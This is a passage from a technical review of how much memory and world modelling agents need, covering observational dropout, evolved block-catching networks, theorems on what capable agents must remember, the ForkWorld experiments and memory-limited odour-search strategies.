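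Recent work on much larger models also found that task success doesn't depend entirely on accurate prediction. Some developers train agents to predict their next observation, hoping this will help them act. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave some agents mismatched prediction targets. In two text-based environments, these agents' predictions were 15.3–61.6% less accurate than those of agents trained on the true targets, but the agents still performed substantially better than the original model. Even random rewards increased the number of tasks that agents solved at least once in 64 attempts. The trained agents considered more possible actions and got stuck in loops less often, so at least some of the benefit came from side effects of training rather than better predictions.

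### Apples, fires and a racing car

Freeman and colleagues also tested observational dropout in a 12 × 12 grid containing 30 apples, which earn reward, and 30 fires, which reduce it. The agent sees a 5 × 5 area. When it moves right, everything in view shifts one column to the left, and the agent can only guess what the new column contains. After five moves in one direction, nothing from the old view remains. Predictions therefore become useless much sooner than in cart-pole, and agents were most likely to learn accurate models at a much higher *p*, about 50%.

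The researchers compared two kinds of internal model. A convolutional network, which applies the same rule to every part of the view, had 1,201 parameters. A fully connected network had 10,650 and could have represented a better predictor, but its agents consistently earned somewhat less reward. Its outputs did not look like predictions, and the policy had apparently learned to use them as a code, much as a recurrent network uses its internal activity.

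The convolutional models were easier to interpret but incomplete. A typical one, from an agent with *p* at 75%, made reliable predictions only for moves down and to the right. The agent could collect plenty of apples with those moves, so it gained little from predicting the results of others, and the model's failure in the other directions was not a failure of training.

In a car-racing game, agents could still drive around the track with 70% of the frames missing. The researchers then froze the agents' internal models and trained a simple linear controller on each model's hidden activity. On average, the controllers did best with models from agents that had seen about 40% of frames, close to the level at which the original agents' driving began to get worse. With fewer real frames, agents relied more on their models but saw too little of an unpredictable track to learn good ones.

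One driving model predicted a bend that was not there, and the error lasted until the next real frame. Such errors can mislead the policy because it cannot distinguish predicted frames from real ones. *Learning to Act under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) avoids this problem in robots that lose a camera view. The robot's policy receives predicted images only while the predictions remain reliable. After that, the system marks the view as missing, and the policy relies on its training with missing views.

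Hiding inputs can also help when a model does learn by predicting. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025), researchers hid random parts of the input while training such a model on six simulated navigation and driving tasks. The model learned more slowly at first but more steadily, and its final scores were similar or slightly higher.

### Measuring what evolved agents know

Freeman and colleagues gave every agent a place to keep an estimate of the world. Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, studied whether simulated evolution would produce such estimates in networks that began with random wiring. They measured the result with a quantity called R. If E is the state of the environment, M the agent's internal state and S what its sensors currently show,

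R = I(E; M | S) = H(E | S) − H(E | S, M)

R is the uncertainty about the world that remains after reading the sensors, minus the uncertainty that remains after also reading the internal state. A camera that stores only its current image has an R of zero. An agent with a positive R has a hidden-state model. *Information-theoretic Neuro-correlates Boost Evolution of Cognitive Systems* (Schossau, Adami and Hintze, 2015) describes R as what a brain knows about its world with its eyes closed.

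The agent moves left or right along the bottom of a 20 × 20 grid whose sides wrap around. Blocks fall diagonally, one at a time, and the agent has to catch blocks two units wide and avoid blocks four units wide. It has two sensors on each side of a two-unit blind spot, and each sensor shows only whether the block is somewhere above it. Only three of the eight possible sensor readings identify the block's size, and no single reading shows which way the block is moving, so the agent has to compare readings from at least two moments to determine its direction.

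Marstaller and colleagues evolved artificial neural networks and "Markov brains" (networks of logic gates), both with ten internal nodes. They ran 200 populations of each kind for 10,000 generations, selecting agents for the number of blocks they handled correctly out of 80. Eighteen populations of Markov brains reached a perfect score. None of the neural networks did, although the best got 77 right.

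R rose with performance in both kinds of network, and it rose further in the Markov brains. Across the 200 Markov-brain populations, R and final score had a correlation of 0.55, but the neural networks showed no such relationship. The Markov brains' movements also came to depend less on what the sensors had shown one step earlier, which suggests that internal state increasingly controlled the movements.

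R could have increased over the generations even if selection did not favour it. Mutations duplicated stretches of the genome more often than they deleted them, so genomes tended to grow, and larger networks might have carried more information. Evolving populations without selection would show how much R rises for this reason alone. The correlation between R and performance among Markov brains is better evidence that the information was useful.

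An agent can also start using memory without a rise in R. Hintze, Kirkpatrick and Adami (2018), in *The structure of evolved representations across different substrates for artificial intelligence*, repeated the experiment in a taller grid, which gives agents more time to observe each block. Out of 400 populations of each type, 154 Markov brain populations, 130 simple recurrent network populations and 64 LSTM populations reached a perfect score. R increased over the generations, but earlier work had found that it changed only slightly in recurrent networks. The wiring of recurrent networks retains traces of past inputs from the start, as in the untrained networks that predicted reward for simulated mice, so they mainly have to evolve a way to use those traces.

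### Why only 0.6 bits?

Albantakis (2017), in *A Tale of Two Animats*, points out that even capable block-catchers reached an R of only about 0.6 bits. She concludes that the task seems to require little information beyond what the sensors supply. Marstaller and colleagues described the environment with four binary facts: whether any sensor is active, whether the block is to the left or right, whether it is large or small, and which way it is moving. The sensors determine the first fact, so R could not have exceeded 3 bits.

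But R is an average over the whole fall of a block, and an agent learns about the block as it watches. An agent that knew nothing beyond its sensors for the first 14 of the 20 steps, then had two bits about the block's size and direction for the last six, would also average 0.6 bits. A low R could mean that the agent remembers little, or that it remembers enough but only when it needs to. R also leaves out anything the four facts don't cover, such as the block's exact distance.

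Internal states carried more information about the block's position two steps earlier than about its present situation. Signals take about two steps to pass through these networks, so some of this memory may simply be transmission delay. In an easier version of the task, with blocks one and three units wide, Albantakis reports that 13 of 50 populations evolved perfect scores, but only six had networks with feedback loops. The other seven had networks in which signals pass in one direction only, so they retain past input only until the signals have passed through.

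Albantakis also notes that R does not show whether information influences behaviour. Schossau and colleagues came closer to testing this by rewarding agents for R as well as for catching and avoiding the right blocks. These populations improved faster and reached higher average scores, so information can be worth keeping before a network has evolved a use for it. But rewarding a larger genome helped even more, so R may have helped by encouraging useful complexity in general.

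### How well can an agent do without memory?

The value of memory in block-catching depends on how well a reactive agent can do. Schossau and colleagues state that no purely reactive agent can solve the task perfectly, but one may still come close. In *Evolutionary Learning Outperforms Reinforcement Learning on Non-Markovian Tasks*, de Croon, van Dartel and Postma evolved memoryless agents for an earlier version in which agents could move up to ten squares at a time. The best scored 88.75%, compared with 50% for random behaviour. Memory could therefore add at most 11.25 percentage points to that score. The limit may be higher in Marstaller and colleagues' version, where agents move only one square at a time.

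Memoryless agents did better when evolved than when trained by reinforcement learning, because the best response to one reading depends on the responses to the others. With two of the four sensors disabled, de Croon and colleagues tested all 194,481 possible policies. The best scored 77.5%, while the policy that chose the action with the highest average score for each reading scored 51.25%. If reinforcement learning fails to find good reactive policies, comparing agents trained with and without memory will overstate the value of memory.

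van Dartel, Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and colleagues (2005), in *Reactive agents and perceptual ambiguity*, explain how agents without memory do so well. Their position relative to the block serves as an external memory, as it did for the robot that had to compare two objects.

A visible record can do the same job. In Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft, an agent earns a point the first time it achieves each of 22 goals, so what it has already done affects how much reward is left. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, trained an agent without memory and found that its estimate of future reward fell as it made progress. To find out why, they swapped the inventories between early and late observations. The late inventory lowered the estimate in both observations in 89.1% of pairs, compared with about 25% if the changes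 had been random. The agent therefore used the inventory to gauge its progress, much as a foraging animal can use its energy reserves to gauge its food supply. The record is incomplete, because goals such as waking up leave nothing in the inventory.

The agent's estimates also reflected the rules of the game. In 95.61% of tests comparing the four combinations of diamond and pickaxe, the estimates were highest when a diamond was in view and the agent had the iron pickaxe needed to mine it. Naderi and colleagues call this a world model. Their tests show that the agent's estimates depend on what it can do with the objects around it, but they don't show that it can predict what the game will look like next or remember anything.

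### Changing the need for memory

Observational dropout is the stronger test of whether agents develop a model because they need one, since Freeman and colleagues changed that need directly and kept the task the same. However, their agents were given a place for memory, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have developed memory without it. The evolved block-catchers did develop memory from random wiring, but their need for it stayed constant in each experiment. Neither experiment penalized agents for using memory or measured its value, so they test whether memory appears where it is useful but not how much an agent should keep.

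Other versions of block-catching vary how much memory the task requires. Albantakis describes a harder version that required more memory, in which agents had to catch blocks three and six units wide and avoid those four and five units wide. The networks that evolved were more interconnected than those from the easy version, where one-way networks had done just as well. An experiment closer to observational dropout would make the sensors gradually less informative and record both R and the best reactive agent's score at each setting. De Croon and colleagues did part of this by disabling sensors. The best memoryless score fell from 88.75% with all four sensors working to about 60% with one, but we can't tell how much of that loss memory could have recovered without a matching score for agents with memory.

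## Theorems on what a successful agent must remember

An experiment can show what some agents remembered, but it takes a proof to show that no agent could do as well while remembering less. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) prove that in some tasks every agent that performs well enough must carry information about a hidden variable in its memory, whatever its design or training.

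### When hidden conditions call for different actions

Their agent can see everything about its surroundings except one hidden variable, the domain. The domain stays fixed for a whole episode and changes what the agent's actions do. The agent knows its goal but has to work out the domain from experience. Suppose that it must pass through the same visible state in two domains, and that the actions that are good there in one domain are all bad in the other. Yamin and colleagues call such a state a bottleneck. Their theorem applies to an agent whose expected return, in both domains, falls short of the best possible by less than

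½ · ρ · γᵀ · ε_gap

The agent's memory at the bottleneck must then differ between the domains, at least in how often each memory state occurs.

The first factor, ρ, is the minimum probability that a near-optimal agent reaches the bottleneck. T is the latest step at which it arrives, so a discount factor of γ multiplies a reward there by at least γᵀ. The value gap, ε_gap, is the smallest loss from taking a bad action at the bottleneck instead of a good one, if the agent acts perfectly afterwards. With ρ = 1, γ = 0.99, T = 10 and a gap of 1, the threshold is about 0.45.

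The proof bounds the probability of a mistake. If an agent takes a bad action at the bottleneck with probability *w*, it loses at least ργᵀε_gap · w. Suppose its memory has the same distribution in both domains. Then it chooses each action with the same probability in both. Since no action is good in both, its probabilities of a mistake in the two domains add up to at least 1, so at least one of them must be at least ½. In that domain the agent loses at least the threshold, which contradicts the assumption about its performance.

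A better agent's memories must differ more between the two domains. In the example, an agent within 0.1 of the best return can make a mistake at most 11% of the time in either domain. The total variation distance between its two memory distributions is therefore at least 0.78. If the domains are equally likely, an ideal probe could identify the domain from the agent's memory at least 89% of the time, though a simple linear probe might do worse.

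We can read the threshold as a value of information. When the domains are equally likely, an agent that cannot tell them apart at the bottleneck loses, on average, at least the threshold amount compared with an agent that knows the domain. The theorem would not apply if one action were good enough in both domains. This resembles De Lara and Gossner's condition for worthless information, that some action stays optimal whatever the agent learns.

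The theorem thus covers the first condition for memory to be worthwhile, that the hidden variable changes which action is best. It assumes the second, that past experience reveals the domain in time, because otherwise an agent couldn't come that close to the best return. When experience doesn't reveal the domain, memory cannot help. *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) analyses the loss that remains when several states fit everything the agent has observed but have no best action in common. The theorem doesn't address the third condition, that the gain from memory justifies the resources it uses.

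*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a related result that assumes only that an agent performs well on average. The agents bet on whether an event will follow a given series of actions. Two histories can end in the same observation even though the event has a probability of at least ½ + *m* after one and at most ½ − *m* after the other. An agent whose memory is the same after both must place the same bets, so on average it falls short of the best possible success rate by a fraction of at least 2*m*/(1 + 2*m*). If the probabilities are 75% and 25%, *m* is 0.25 and the shortfall is at least a third. When the probabilities are close to even, a wrong bet lowers the success rate only slightly, so a good agent can ignore the difference.

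### ForkWorld

Yamin and colleagues illustrate their theorem with ForkWorld, a small grid in which a corridor leads to a fork with one arm going up and the other down, each three steps long. The agent sees its position and which end it has to reach, but in half the episodes the "up" and "down" controls are swapped. Reaching the correct end earns 1, each step subtracts 0.01, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. Moving along the corridor doesn't reveal whether the controls are swapped, so the agent can find out only by trying a vertical move.

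The researchers trained eight copies each of six agents by Q-learning, for 5,000 episodes. Two of the agents had no memory, and one of these received the setting of the controls as an extra input. Another agent saw its last three observations and the two actions between them. The other three were recurrent networks, one of which also received the setting of the controls. After training, the researchers used linear probes to read the setting of the controls from the internal activity of four of the agents at the fork. They also trained a small network, the decoder, to predict an agent's next position from its internal activity and its action.

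| Agent | Success rate | Probe accuracy, first visit to fork | Probe accuracy, later visits | Decoder error at fork | Error of always guessing the commonest next position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Three-step window | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Recurrent | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| Recurrent, sees past actions | 0.78 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
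| No memory, knows controls | 1.00 | – | – | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Recurrent, knows controls | 0.78 | – | – | 0.00 | 0.52 |

On the first visit, the probes did no better than chance for any agent, because none had yet tried a vertical move. After an agent had entered an arm and come back, the probes could read the controls almost perfectly from every agent with memory, but still not at all from the agent without it.

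This fits the reasoning behind the theorem, but ForkWorld does not meet the theorem's requirement for near-optimal performance. With γ = 0.99, an agent at the fork can expect 0.950 if it turns the right way at once, 0.931 if it wastes a step first, and 0.912 if it steps into the wrong arm and comes back. The gap is therefore about 0.02, and since the fork is three steps from the start, the threshold is about 0.0095. An agent that doesn't know the controls when it arrives does best across both domains by guessing at random and correcting any mistake immediately, which loses about 0.019 in each. Even a perfect learner therefore misses the threshold, and its memory need not differ between the domains when it first reaches the fork.

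Memory is worth far more in ForkWorld than one would guess from this tiny threshold. An agent with memory can earn about 0.87 on average, whereas the best deterministic agent without memory earns about 0.42. The value gap is small because it is calculated for an agent that acts perfectly after a wrong turn, but an agent without memory would make the same wrong turn every time it came back to the fork.

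### Three awkward success rates

The memoryless agent scored only 0.19, although it could have succeeded half the time by always pressing the same button for a given goal. Yamin and colleagues explain that the same view of the fork called for opposite actions in different episodes, so the agent's estimates never settled and it often dithered there until time ran out. The theorem implies only that a memoryless agent cannot be near-optimal, although they treat this failure as something it predicts. Because training did not find the best memoryless policy, the difference between 0.19 and 0.88 overstates what memory adds. Reinforcement learning also failed to find the best reactive policy for De Croon and colleagues' block-catching agents.

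A memoryless agent that randomizes its actions can succeed more than half the time, because it can see when it is in the wrong arm. This contradicts Yamin and colleagues, who also describe 50% as a ceiling for any memoryless agent. Suppose the agent has to go up and the episode ends when it reaches either end. At the fork and in the upper arm, it presses "up" or "down" with equal probability. One step into the lower arm, it presses "down" 80% of the time, and two steps in, it presses "up" 90% of the time. Given unlimited time, this agent succeeds in 54% of episodes with normal controls and 64% with swapped ones. Within the 50 steps allowed, it still succeeds more than half the time in both cases.

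The three-step window did better than the recurrent networks, even though a recurrent network can remember for much longer. Longer memory has no value in ForkWorld because every vertical move shows again which way the controls work, so an agent needs to remember only its previous position and what it pressed there. The window provides this information directly, while a recurrent network has to learn to keep it. The difference is also uncertain because it rests on only 32 cases per type of agent, from eight trained copies tested on four combinations of goal and controls. Nothing was random in the final tests, so each copy either always or never succeeded in a given combination. The window agents succeeded in 28 cases and the recurrent ones in 24 or 25.

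The recurrent network that received the setting of the controls had nothing to remember, yet it scored 0.78, while the memoryless agent with the same information scored 1.00. Its failures must have come from the difficulty of training a recurrent network, which is one of the drawbacks of adding memory. The recurrent network that received its past actions but had to discover the setting also scored 0.78. Receiving the setting therefore made no measurable difference to the recurrent networks, and we can infer little from their shortfall about whether they remembered enough.

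The decoder errors are hard to interpret because they depend on how the agent behaves. An agent that turns into an arm at once and corrects any mistake visits the fork once in half of its episodes and twice in the rest. On the first visit, no decoder can correctly predict the result of a vertical move more than half the time. Averaged over all visits, even an ideal decoder would be wrong a third of the time, which matches the window agent's error of 0.33. The recurrent networks' lower errors must come from extra visits to the fork, or from moves there that the controls don't affect. They could therefore be a sign of less efficient behaviour.

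Yamin and colleagues ran the decoder to illustrate a second theorem, on when memory contains a transition model. If a goal gives a reward of 1 when the next state is s′ and 0 otherwise, the expected return of an action is the probability that it leads to s′. So if one can predict the returns for all such goals from an agent's memory, one can also reconstruct the transition probabilities from it. But the theorem assumes that memory contains enough information to predict these returns, which good performance on the original task does not guarantee.

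### Extracting a transition model from an agent's choices

In *General agents contain world models*, Jonathan Richens and colleagues assume only that the agent is competent. Its environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, with fixed transition probabilities and a route from every state to every other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching a certain state next or eventually, or several such sequences joined by "or". A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. To count as competent, the agent must achieve every goal of depth up to *n* with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability.

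To find the probability *p* that action *a* in state *s* leads to s′, an analyst gives the agent a goal with two options. The agent must return to *s* a set number of times, take action *a* each time, and arrive in s′ either at most *r* times or more than *r* times. The two options start with different actions, so the agent's first move shows which one it is pursuing.

Suppose *p* is 0.3 and there are ten tries. The probability of arriving in s′ at most twice is 0.38, and at most three times is 0.65. An optimal agent therefore chooses "more than *r*" when *r* is 2 or less and "at most *r*" when it is 3 or more. The analyst can raise *r* until the agent's choice switches and learn that *p* is about 3/10, and more tries give a finer estimate.

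For an imperfect agent, the switch may come a little early or late. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The table gives this limit for p = 0.3.

| Goal depth | Failure rate δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

An agent that achieves even a tenth of the best possible success rate on very deep goals must have learned *p* fairly accurately. With many tries, one option is almost certain to succeed and the other almost certain to fail, unless *r* is close to the switching point. A deterministic agent that chose wrongly at any other value of *r* would fall below a tenth of the best possible rate.

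Rare transitions are an exception. If *p* is 0.001, the limit at depth 101 and δ = 0.1 is about 0.005, five times *p*, so an agent can meet the standard without encoding whether such a transition ever happens.

This requirement does not apply to short-sighted agents. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent only has to achieve its goal on the next step, even a perfect policy cannot be used to bound the transition probabilities. The agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. Similarly, an agent balancing a pole does not need to know the pole's exact length, because its best action does not depend on it.

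In value-of-information terms, the either-or goals make every transition probability relevant to some decision. For each *r*, there is a goal whose best first action depends on whether *p* is above or below about r/n, so a good agent must know *p* to that precision. The theorem depends heavily on these goals, which are unusual. Few animals or robots ever have to choose between making something happen at most 30 times and making it happen more than 30 times. Richens and colleagues point out that the proof needs only a small number of these goals, and they expect that other simple tasks would also work.

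They tested the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Agents trained on longer records of random behaviour could achieve deeper goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to any of the agents, but the average error of the extracted model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Nayebi later proved a version that requires only low average losses on the either-or goals and also covers agents that act at random. This version helps explain why the method worked.

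Richens and Tom Everitt (2024) had earlier proved a similar result for agents that adapt to changes in the environment instead of to new goals. Such agents must learn a causal model, which Richens and colleagues show is a stronger requirement. For example, the state might consist of two variables, one of which influences the other within a single step. An agent that knows how its actions change the pair can achieve any goal without knowing which variable influences the other. But if something outside the agent's control disturbs one variable, the agent needs to know the direction of influence to predict what happens to the other.

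### Worlds the agent cannot see

The proof covers only environments in which the agent can see the whole state, so it concerns transition models, not hidden-state models. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that see only part of the state and to stochastic agents. For stochastic agents, the failure rate must be below one half, because on an either-or goal an agent that chooses its first move by coin toss achieves at least half the best possible success rate, and its choices reveal nothing about *p*.

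The extension to hidden states holds even if every state looks the same. Cifuentes calls this counterintuitive and explains that the goals refer to the true states of the world and have no deadline. An agent that wanders at random will eventually visit state *s* and take action *a* there as many times as the goal requires, without ever knowing that it has done so. The agent needs skill only for its first move, when it bets on "at most *r*" or "more than *r*", and to bet well it must know *p* but not which state it is in.

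This agent has a transition model but no hidden-state model. It uses memory only to know that the first move is over. The theorem therefore doesn't support the idea that a capable agent in a partly hidden world must track what it can't see. Cifuentes also notes that if the goals referred to observations instead of true states, an agent in a world where everything looks alike could be optimal without knowing anything about the underlying states. The result might fail if the agent also had to finish quickly, because wandering at random would no longer be good enough.

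Cifuentes also reduces the number of goals an agent must master. The original either-or goals combine a huge number of sequences of successes and failures. His version, for deterministic agents, offers only two sequences, such as reaching s′ on each of *r* tries or missing it on each of *k* tries. Varying *r* and *k* is enough to estimate *p*, with an error that shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n.

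### How much one goal reveals

Most trained agents have a single reward function. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate that an optimal policy for one reward function carries n log₂ m bits of information about an environment with *n* states and *m* actions. This holds for any reward that depends only on the state and is not the same in every state.

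The proof uses a symmetry between policies. There are mⁿ deterministic policies that choose an action from the current state. Suppose an observer initially considers every possible set of transition probabilities equally likely. For any two policies, swapping the effects of the actions on which they differ turns an environment where the first is best into one where the second is best. Each policy is therefore best in an equal share of environments, and ties are so rare that they don't matter. Learning which policy is best narrows the possibilities by a factor of mⁿ, which is n log₂ m bits of information.

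For 20 states and five actions, this is about 46 bits. The environment has 1,900 independent transition probabilities, so one optimal policy reveals only a small part of what there is to know. Writing the policy down as a list of actions takes exactly the same number of bits. Under the observer's starting assumption, every entry in the list is informative about the world. In a more orderly world, the list would be partly predictable and carry fewer bits. In the corridor of a T-maze, for example, the best action is the same at every step.

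Harwood and colleagues assume that the state is visible and the policy has no memory, so the 46 bits belong to a reactive agent. Training fixes these bits, and they don't change within an episode. A reactive policy can thus contain a lot of information about how the world works without tracking the world's current state. Harwood and colleagues don't consider policies that are good but not optimal, and it is not known how quickly the information falls as performance drops.

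### Why more goals make more variables worth knowing

A hidden variable that is useless for one goal may be valuable for another. In ForkWorld, for example, an agent that had to reach the end of the corridor could ignore the controls. If the agent may get any of several goals, a hidden variable has value if it matters for at least one of them. Adding goals can therefore increase the number of variables that have some value.

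How much an agent must remember depends on when it learns its goal. Suppose an agent briefly sees ten switches, each up or down, and later has to act on one of them. If it knows in advance which switch will matter, it needs to remember only one bit, but if it finds out afterwards, it needs all ten to succeed every time.

But each variable may be worth less on average. Suppose an agent that always needs the same switch gains 0.5 per episode by remembering it. If each of the ten switches is equally likely to matter, remembering any one of them gains an average of 0.05. If each remembered switch also subtracts 0.1 per episode, the agent with one goal should remember its switch and the agent with ten goals should remember nothing. A wider range of goals makes more variables useful, but if the penalty for memory is large enough, the agent may still do best to remember none of them.

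Yamin et al. and Richens et al. avoid this conclusion by requiring agents to do well at every goal, so a rare goal counts as much as a common one. Nayebi averages over goals instead, which gives rare goals much less weight. Suppose an agent's average loss is 1%, and each bet is on an event with a probability of 75% after one history and 25% after another. If a kind of bet makes up half of all tests, the agent's memory can confuse such histories in at most 6% of cases, but if it makes up only 1% of tests, the formula gives no limit.

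Evolution and reinforcement learning both reward average performance, so Nayebi's version is the better guide to what they will produce. It implies that to infer what an agent remembers, we need to know how many goals it can pursue, how often each goal came up in training, and how much the agent lost by failing at it.

### What a policy implies and what an agent represents

The idea that success requires a model is much older than these theorems. In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System." A regulator is a device, such as a thermostat, that keeps something within bounds.

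According to *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025), critics find the 1970 paper's definitions of "model" and "good" too loose and doubt that its proof supports the claim in its title. Richens and colleagues add that the proof shows only that, under strong assumptions, the best regulator responds to each state in a fixed way. A device that responded the same way to every state would meet that condition.

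Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a version that holds for every successful regulator, but with a much weaker meaning of "model". They consider every pair of agent state and world state from which regulation continues indefinitely. For each agent state, an observer can attribute to the agent the belief that the world is in one of the states paired with that agent state. They prove that these attributed beliefs change consistently as the agent acts and receives new input.

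The attributed model may be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which does its job perfectly and has only one internal state. An observer can attribute a belief to it, but that belief never changes, unlike a detective's beliefs, which change with each new clue. By the definition used here, the doorstop has no hidden-state model, because its single state cannot carry information about anything that varies.

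An optimal policy can likewise imply facts about the world that the agent does not represent. If a biologist knew that a forager's inherited threshold for leaving a patch was optimal, they could work out how rich its habitat was. The forager has only the threshold, which stays the same whatever it experiences. Harwood's 46 bits are information of this kind, available to an observer who knows the reward and knows that the policy is optimal.

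The extraction method of Richens and colleagues also works without access to the network's internal activity, because it needs only the agent's choices. It shows that the transition probabilities can be recovered from those choices, but Richens and colleagues stress that it does not show that the agent uses a model to plan. It can also miss knowledge that a probe would find, for example in an agent that understands its world but plans badly.

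The theorems on memory also constrain the agent's internal state. At the bottleneck, the past can influence an action only through memory, so an agent that acts differently there in two domains must have memories that differ in a way that affects its choice. The difference can't consist only of unused information, which probes sometimes find. The theorems don't specify the form of the memory, and in ForkWorld remembering the last position and button press is enough.

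The memory also doesn't have to be inside the agent if the agent can change what it will see later. The robot that compared two objects did this by moving. Two histories that would have led to the same visible state then lead to different ones, so the bottleneck disappears. A theorem can therefore prove that internal memory is necessary only for tasks that prevent the agent from leaving itself a visible record.

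## Searching for an odour source with little memory

A proof that a task requires memory doesn't necessarily show how much memory is worth having. Researchers have studied that question closely for animals and robots that follow a smell to its source. A male moth can find a female about 100 metres away, but it smells nothing for much of the journey. Turbulence breaks the odour into thin filaments with clean air between them, so an insect tens of metres from the source may go tens of seconds without a whiff. It can't simply move towards the stronger smell, as bacteria do, because in turbulent air that direction often leads away from the source.

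The hidden variable is the source's position relative to the searcher. Knowing this position has high value because the searcher could then take the shortest path. Past whiffs also provide information about the position that the current observation usually doesn't. Value-of-information theory therefore predicts that a good searcher will use memory, though that memory need not be a map.

### A probability for every place

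The most complete memory is a belief that assigns a probability to every place the source might be. Heinonen, Biferale and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal policies for Bayesian olfactory search in turbulent flows*, gave such a belief to a simulated insect on a grid of 81 × 41 cells. At each step the insect moves to a neighbouring cell and registers either a whiff or nothing. If it is *r* cells from the source, and *x* of that distance is downwind, the average number of whiffs per step is

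h = (S/r) · exp(Vx/2D − r/λ)

S is the strength of the source, V is the wind speed and D is the rate at which turbulence spreads the odour. The length λ depends on V, D and how long the odour lasts. The probability of at least one whiff is 1 − e^(−h). At the middle of the study's three source strengths, an insect ten cells directly downwind of the source registers a whiff in about 20% of steps. This drops to about 2.5% at fifty cells downwind and almost zero at five cells upwind.

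The insect uses these probabilities to update its belief by Bayes' rule after each whiff or blank. Suppose it stays still and the source is equally likely to be ten or fifty cells upwind. One whiff raises the probability of the nearer position from 0.5 to 0.89, and about eleven blanks would bring it back to 0.5.

The insect still needs a rule for turning its belief into moves. The best-known rule is infotaxis, which Massimo Vergassola and colleagues published in 2007. For each possible move, the searcher calculates how uncertain it expects to be afterwards:

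expected uncertainty = P(whiff) · H(belief after a whiff) + P(blank) · H(belief after a blank)

H is the entropy of the belief. Finding the source would reduce the entropy to zero, so this outcome adds nothing to the sum. The searcher makes the move with the lowest sum. Under infotaxis, the searcher therefore plans only one step ahead and seeks information whether or not it will shorten the search.

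A planner instead estimates how soon the searcher can reach the source from each belief if it acts well from then on. The set of possible beliefs is infinite, so Heinonen and colleagues used the Perseus algorithm to calculate values for a sample of 45,000 beliefs. The resulting policy beat infotaxis and every other rule of thumb they tested, at all three source strengths.

Both methods need a lot of memory and computation. The belief consists of 3,321 probabilities. At each step, infotaxis considers four moves with two possible observations each, so it calculates about 27,000 updated probabilities. The planner does most of its work beforehand but still has to update the whole belief during the search. In *Alternation emerges as a multi-modal strategy for turbulent odor navigation*, where an agent can sniff either the ground or the air, the grid has 18,000 states. The searcher must also know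 the wind, its own movements and the formula for whiffs, which Heinonen and colleagues suggest an insect might know by instinct.

### When the map relies on a wrong model

Bayes' rule as used here treats each observation as separate evidence about the source, but in real turbulence one filament can produce several whiffs in a row. In the example above, three whiffs multiply the odds of the nearer position by about 460. If all three came from the same filament, the correct factor would be closer to 8.

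Heinonen, Biferale and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in detailed simulations of turbulence in *Exploring Bayesian olfactory search in realistic turbulent flows*. They also derived an upper limit on how long a stationary searcher needs to estimate the source's position. If successive observations have a positive correlation ρ, the limit is proportional to (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.9 makes it 19 times as long as with independent observations.

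In a strong wind, the planner still did better than infotaxis and its variants. Without wind, where the correlations were very strong, the variants beat the planner by a considerable margin, and plain infotaxis was often the best of them. The planner's policy was nearly optimal for a world in which whiffs are independent, but the simulated world was too different from that. Observing more often than the searcher moved made the search worse, because these searchers treated repeated evidence as new.

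### Controllers with a few internal states

A purely reactive searcher that detects only whether odour is present must respond to every blank (a moment without odour) with the same action or the same random mix of actions. This is a serious handicap, because the searcher has reason to continue upwind if it is inside the plume but to search elsewhere if it is outside. Moths deal with this by "surging" upwind after a whiff and "casting" from side to side when they lose the scent. In a review, Celani and Panizon (2024) point out that a searcher whose casts widen with time since the last whiff needs an internal clock, so it is no longer purely reactive.

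A finite-state controller adds memory in the smallest possible steps. It has a handful of internal states, and for each combination of state and observation it has a set of probabilities for the next move and the next state. With |M| states, |Y| observations and |A| moves, the number of adjustable probabilities is at most

|Y| · |M| · (|A| · |M| − 1)

With two observations and four moves, the policy has 6 free parameters for one memory state, 28 for two, 66 for three and 120 for four. Three memory states can hold at most 1.6 bits of information about the past.

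Antonio Celani, Emanuele Panizon and Kyrell Verano applied such controllers to odour search. Their physics institute in Trieste reports that the controllers reproduced key behaviour seen in nature (ICTP, 2023). Verano's *Navigating Complex Environments with Finite-State Controllers* describes how the behaviour changed as the number of states grew. The best controller with one state was the best reactive policy. With two states, the searcher surged upwind and then wandered back at random. With three, it surged and cast like a moth, without being programmed to. With four, it combined patterns from the smaller controllers.

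The internal states came to work as both a clock and a rough map, so they carried some information about the searcher's position, but far too coarsely to reconstruct the belief. The optimization can get stuck at a local optimum, and the second-best three-state controller searched in a different way. The amount of memory an agent has therefore doesn't determine how the agent will use it.

These controllers also depend on knowledge outside their memory. They were optimized using a known wind direction and the probability of a whiff at each place. Their fixed probabilities therefore reflect the general shape of the plume, just as evolution can fit a forager's inherited threshold to a constant habitat.

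### How long should a searcher remember a smell?

Simple memory works here partly because the searcher can make good decisions without knowing exactly where the source is. While the searcher is inside the plume, moving upwind is usually right whether the source is ten cells away or fifty. The searcher mainly needs to know whether it has left the plume.

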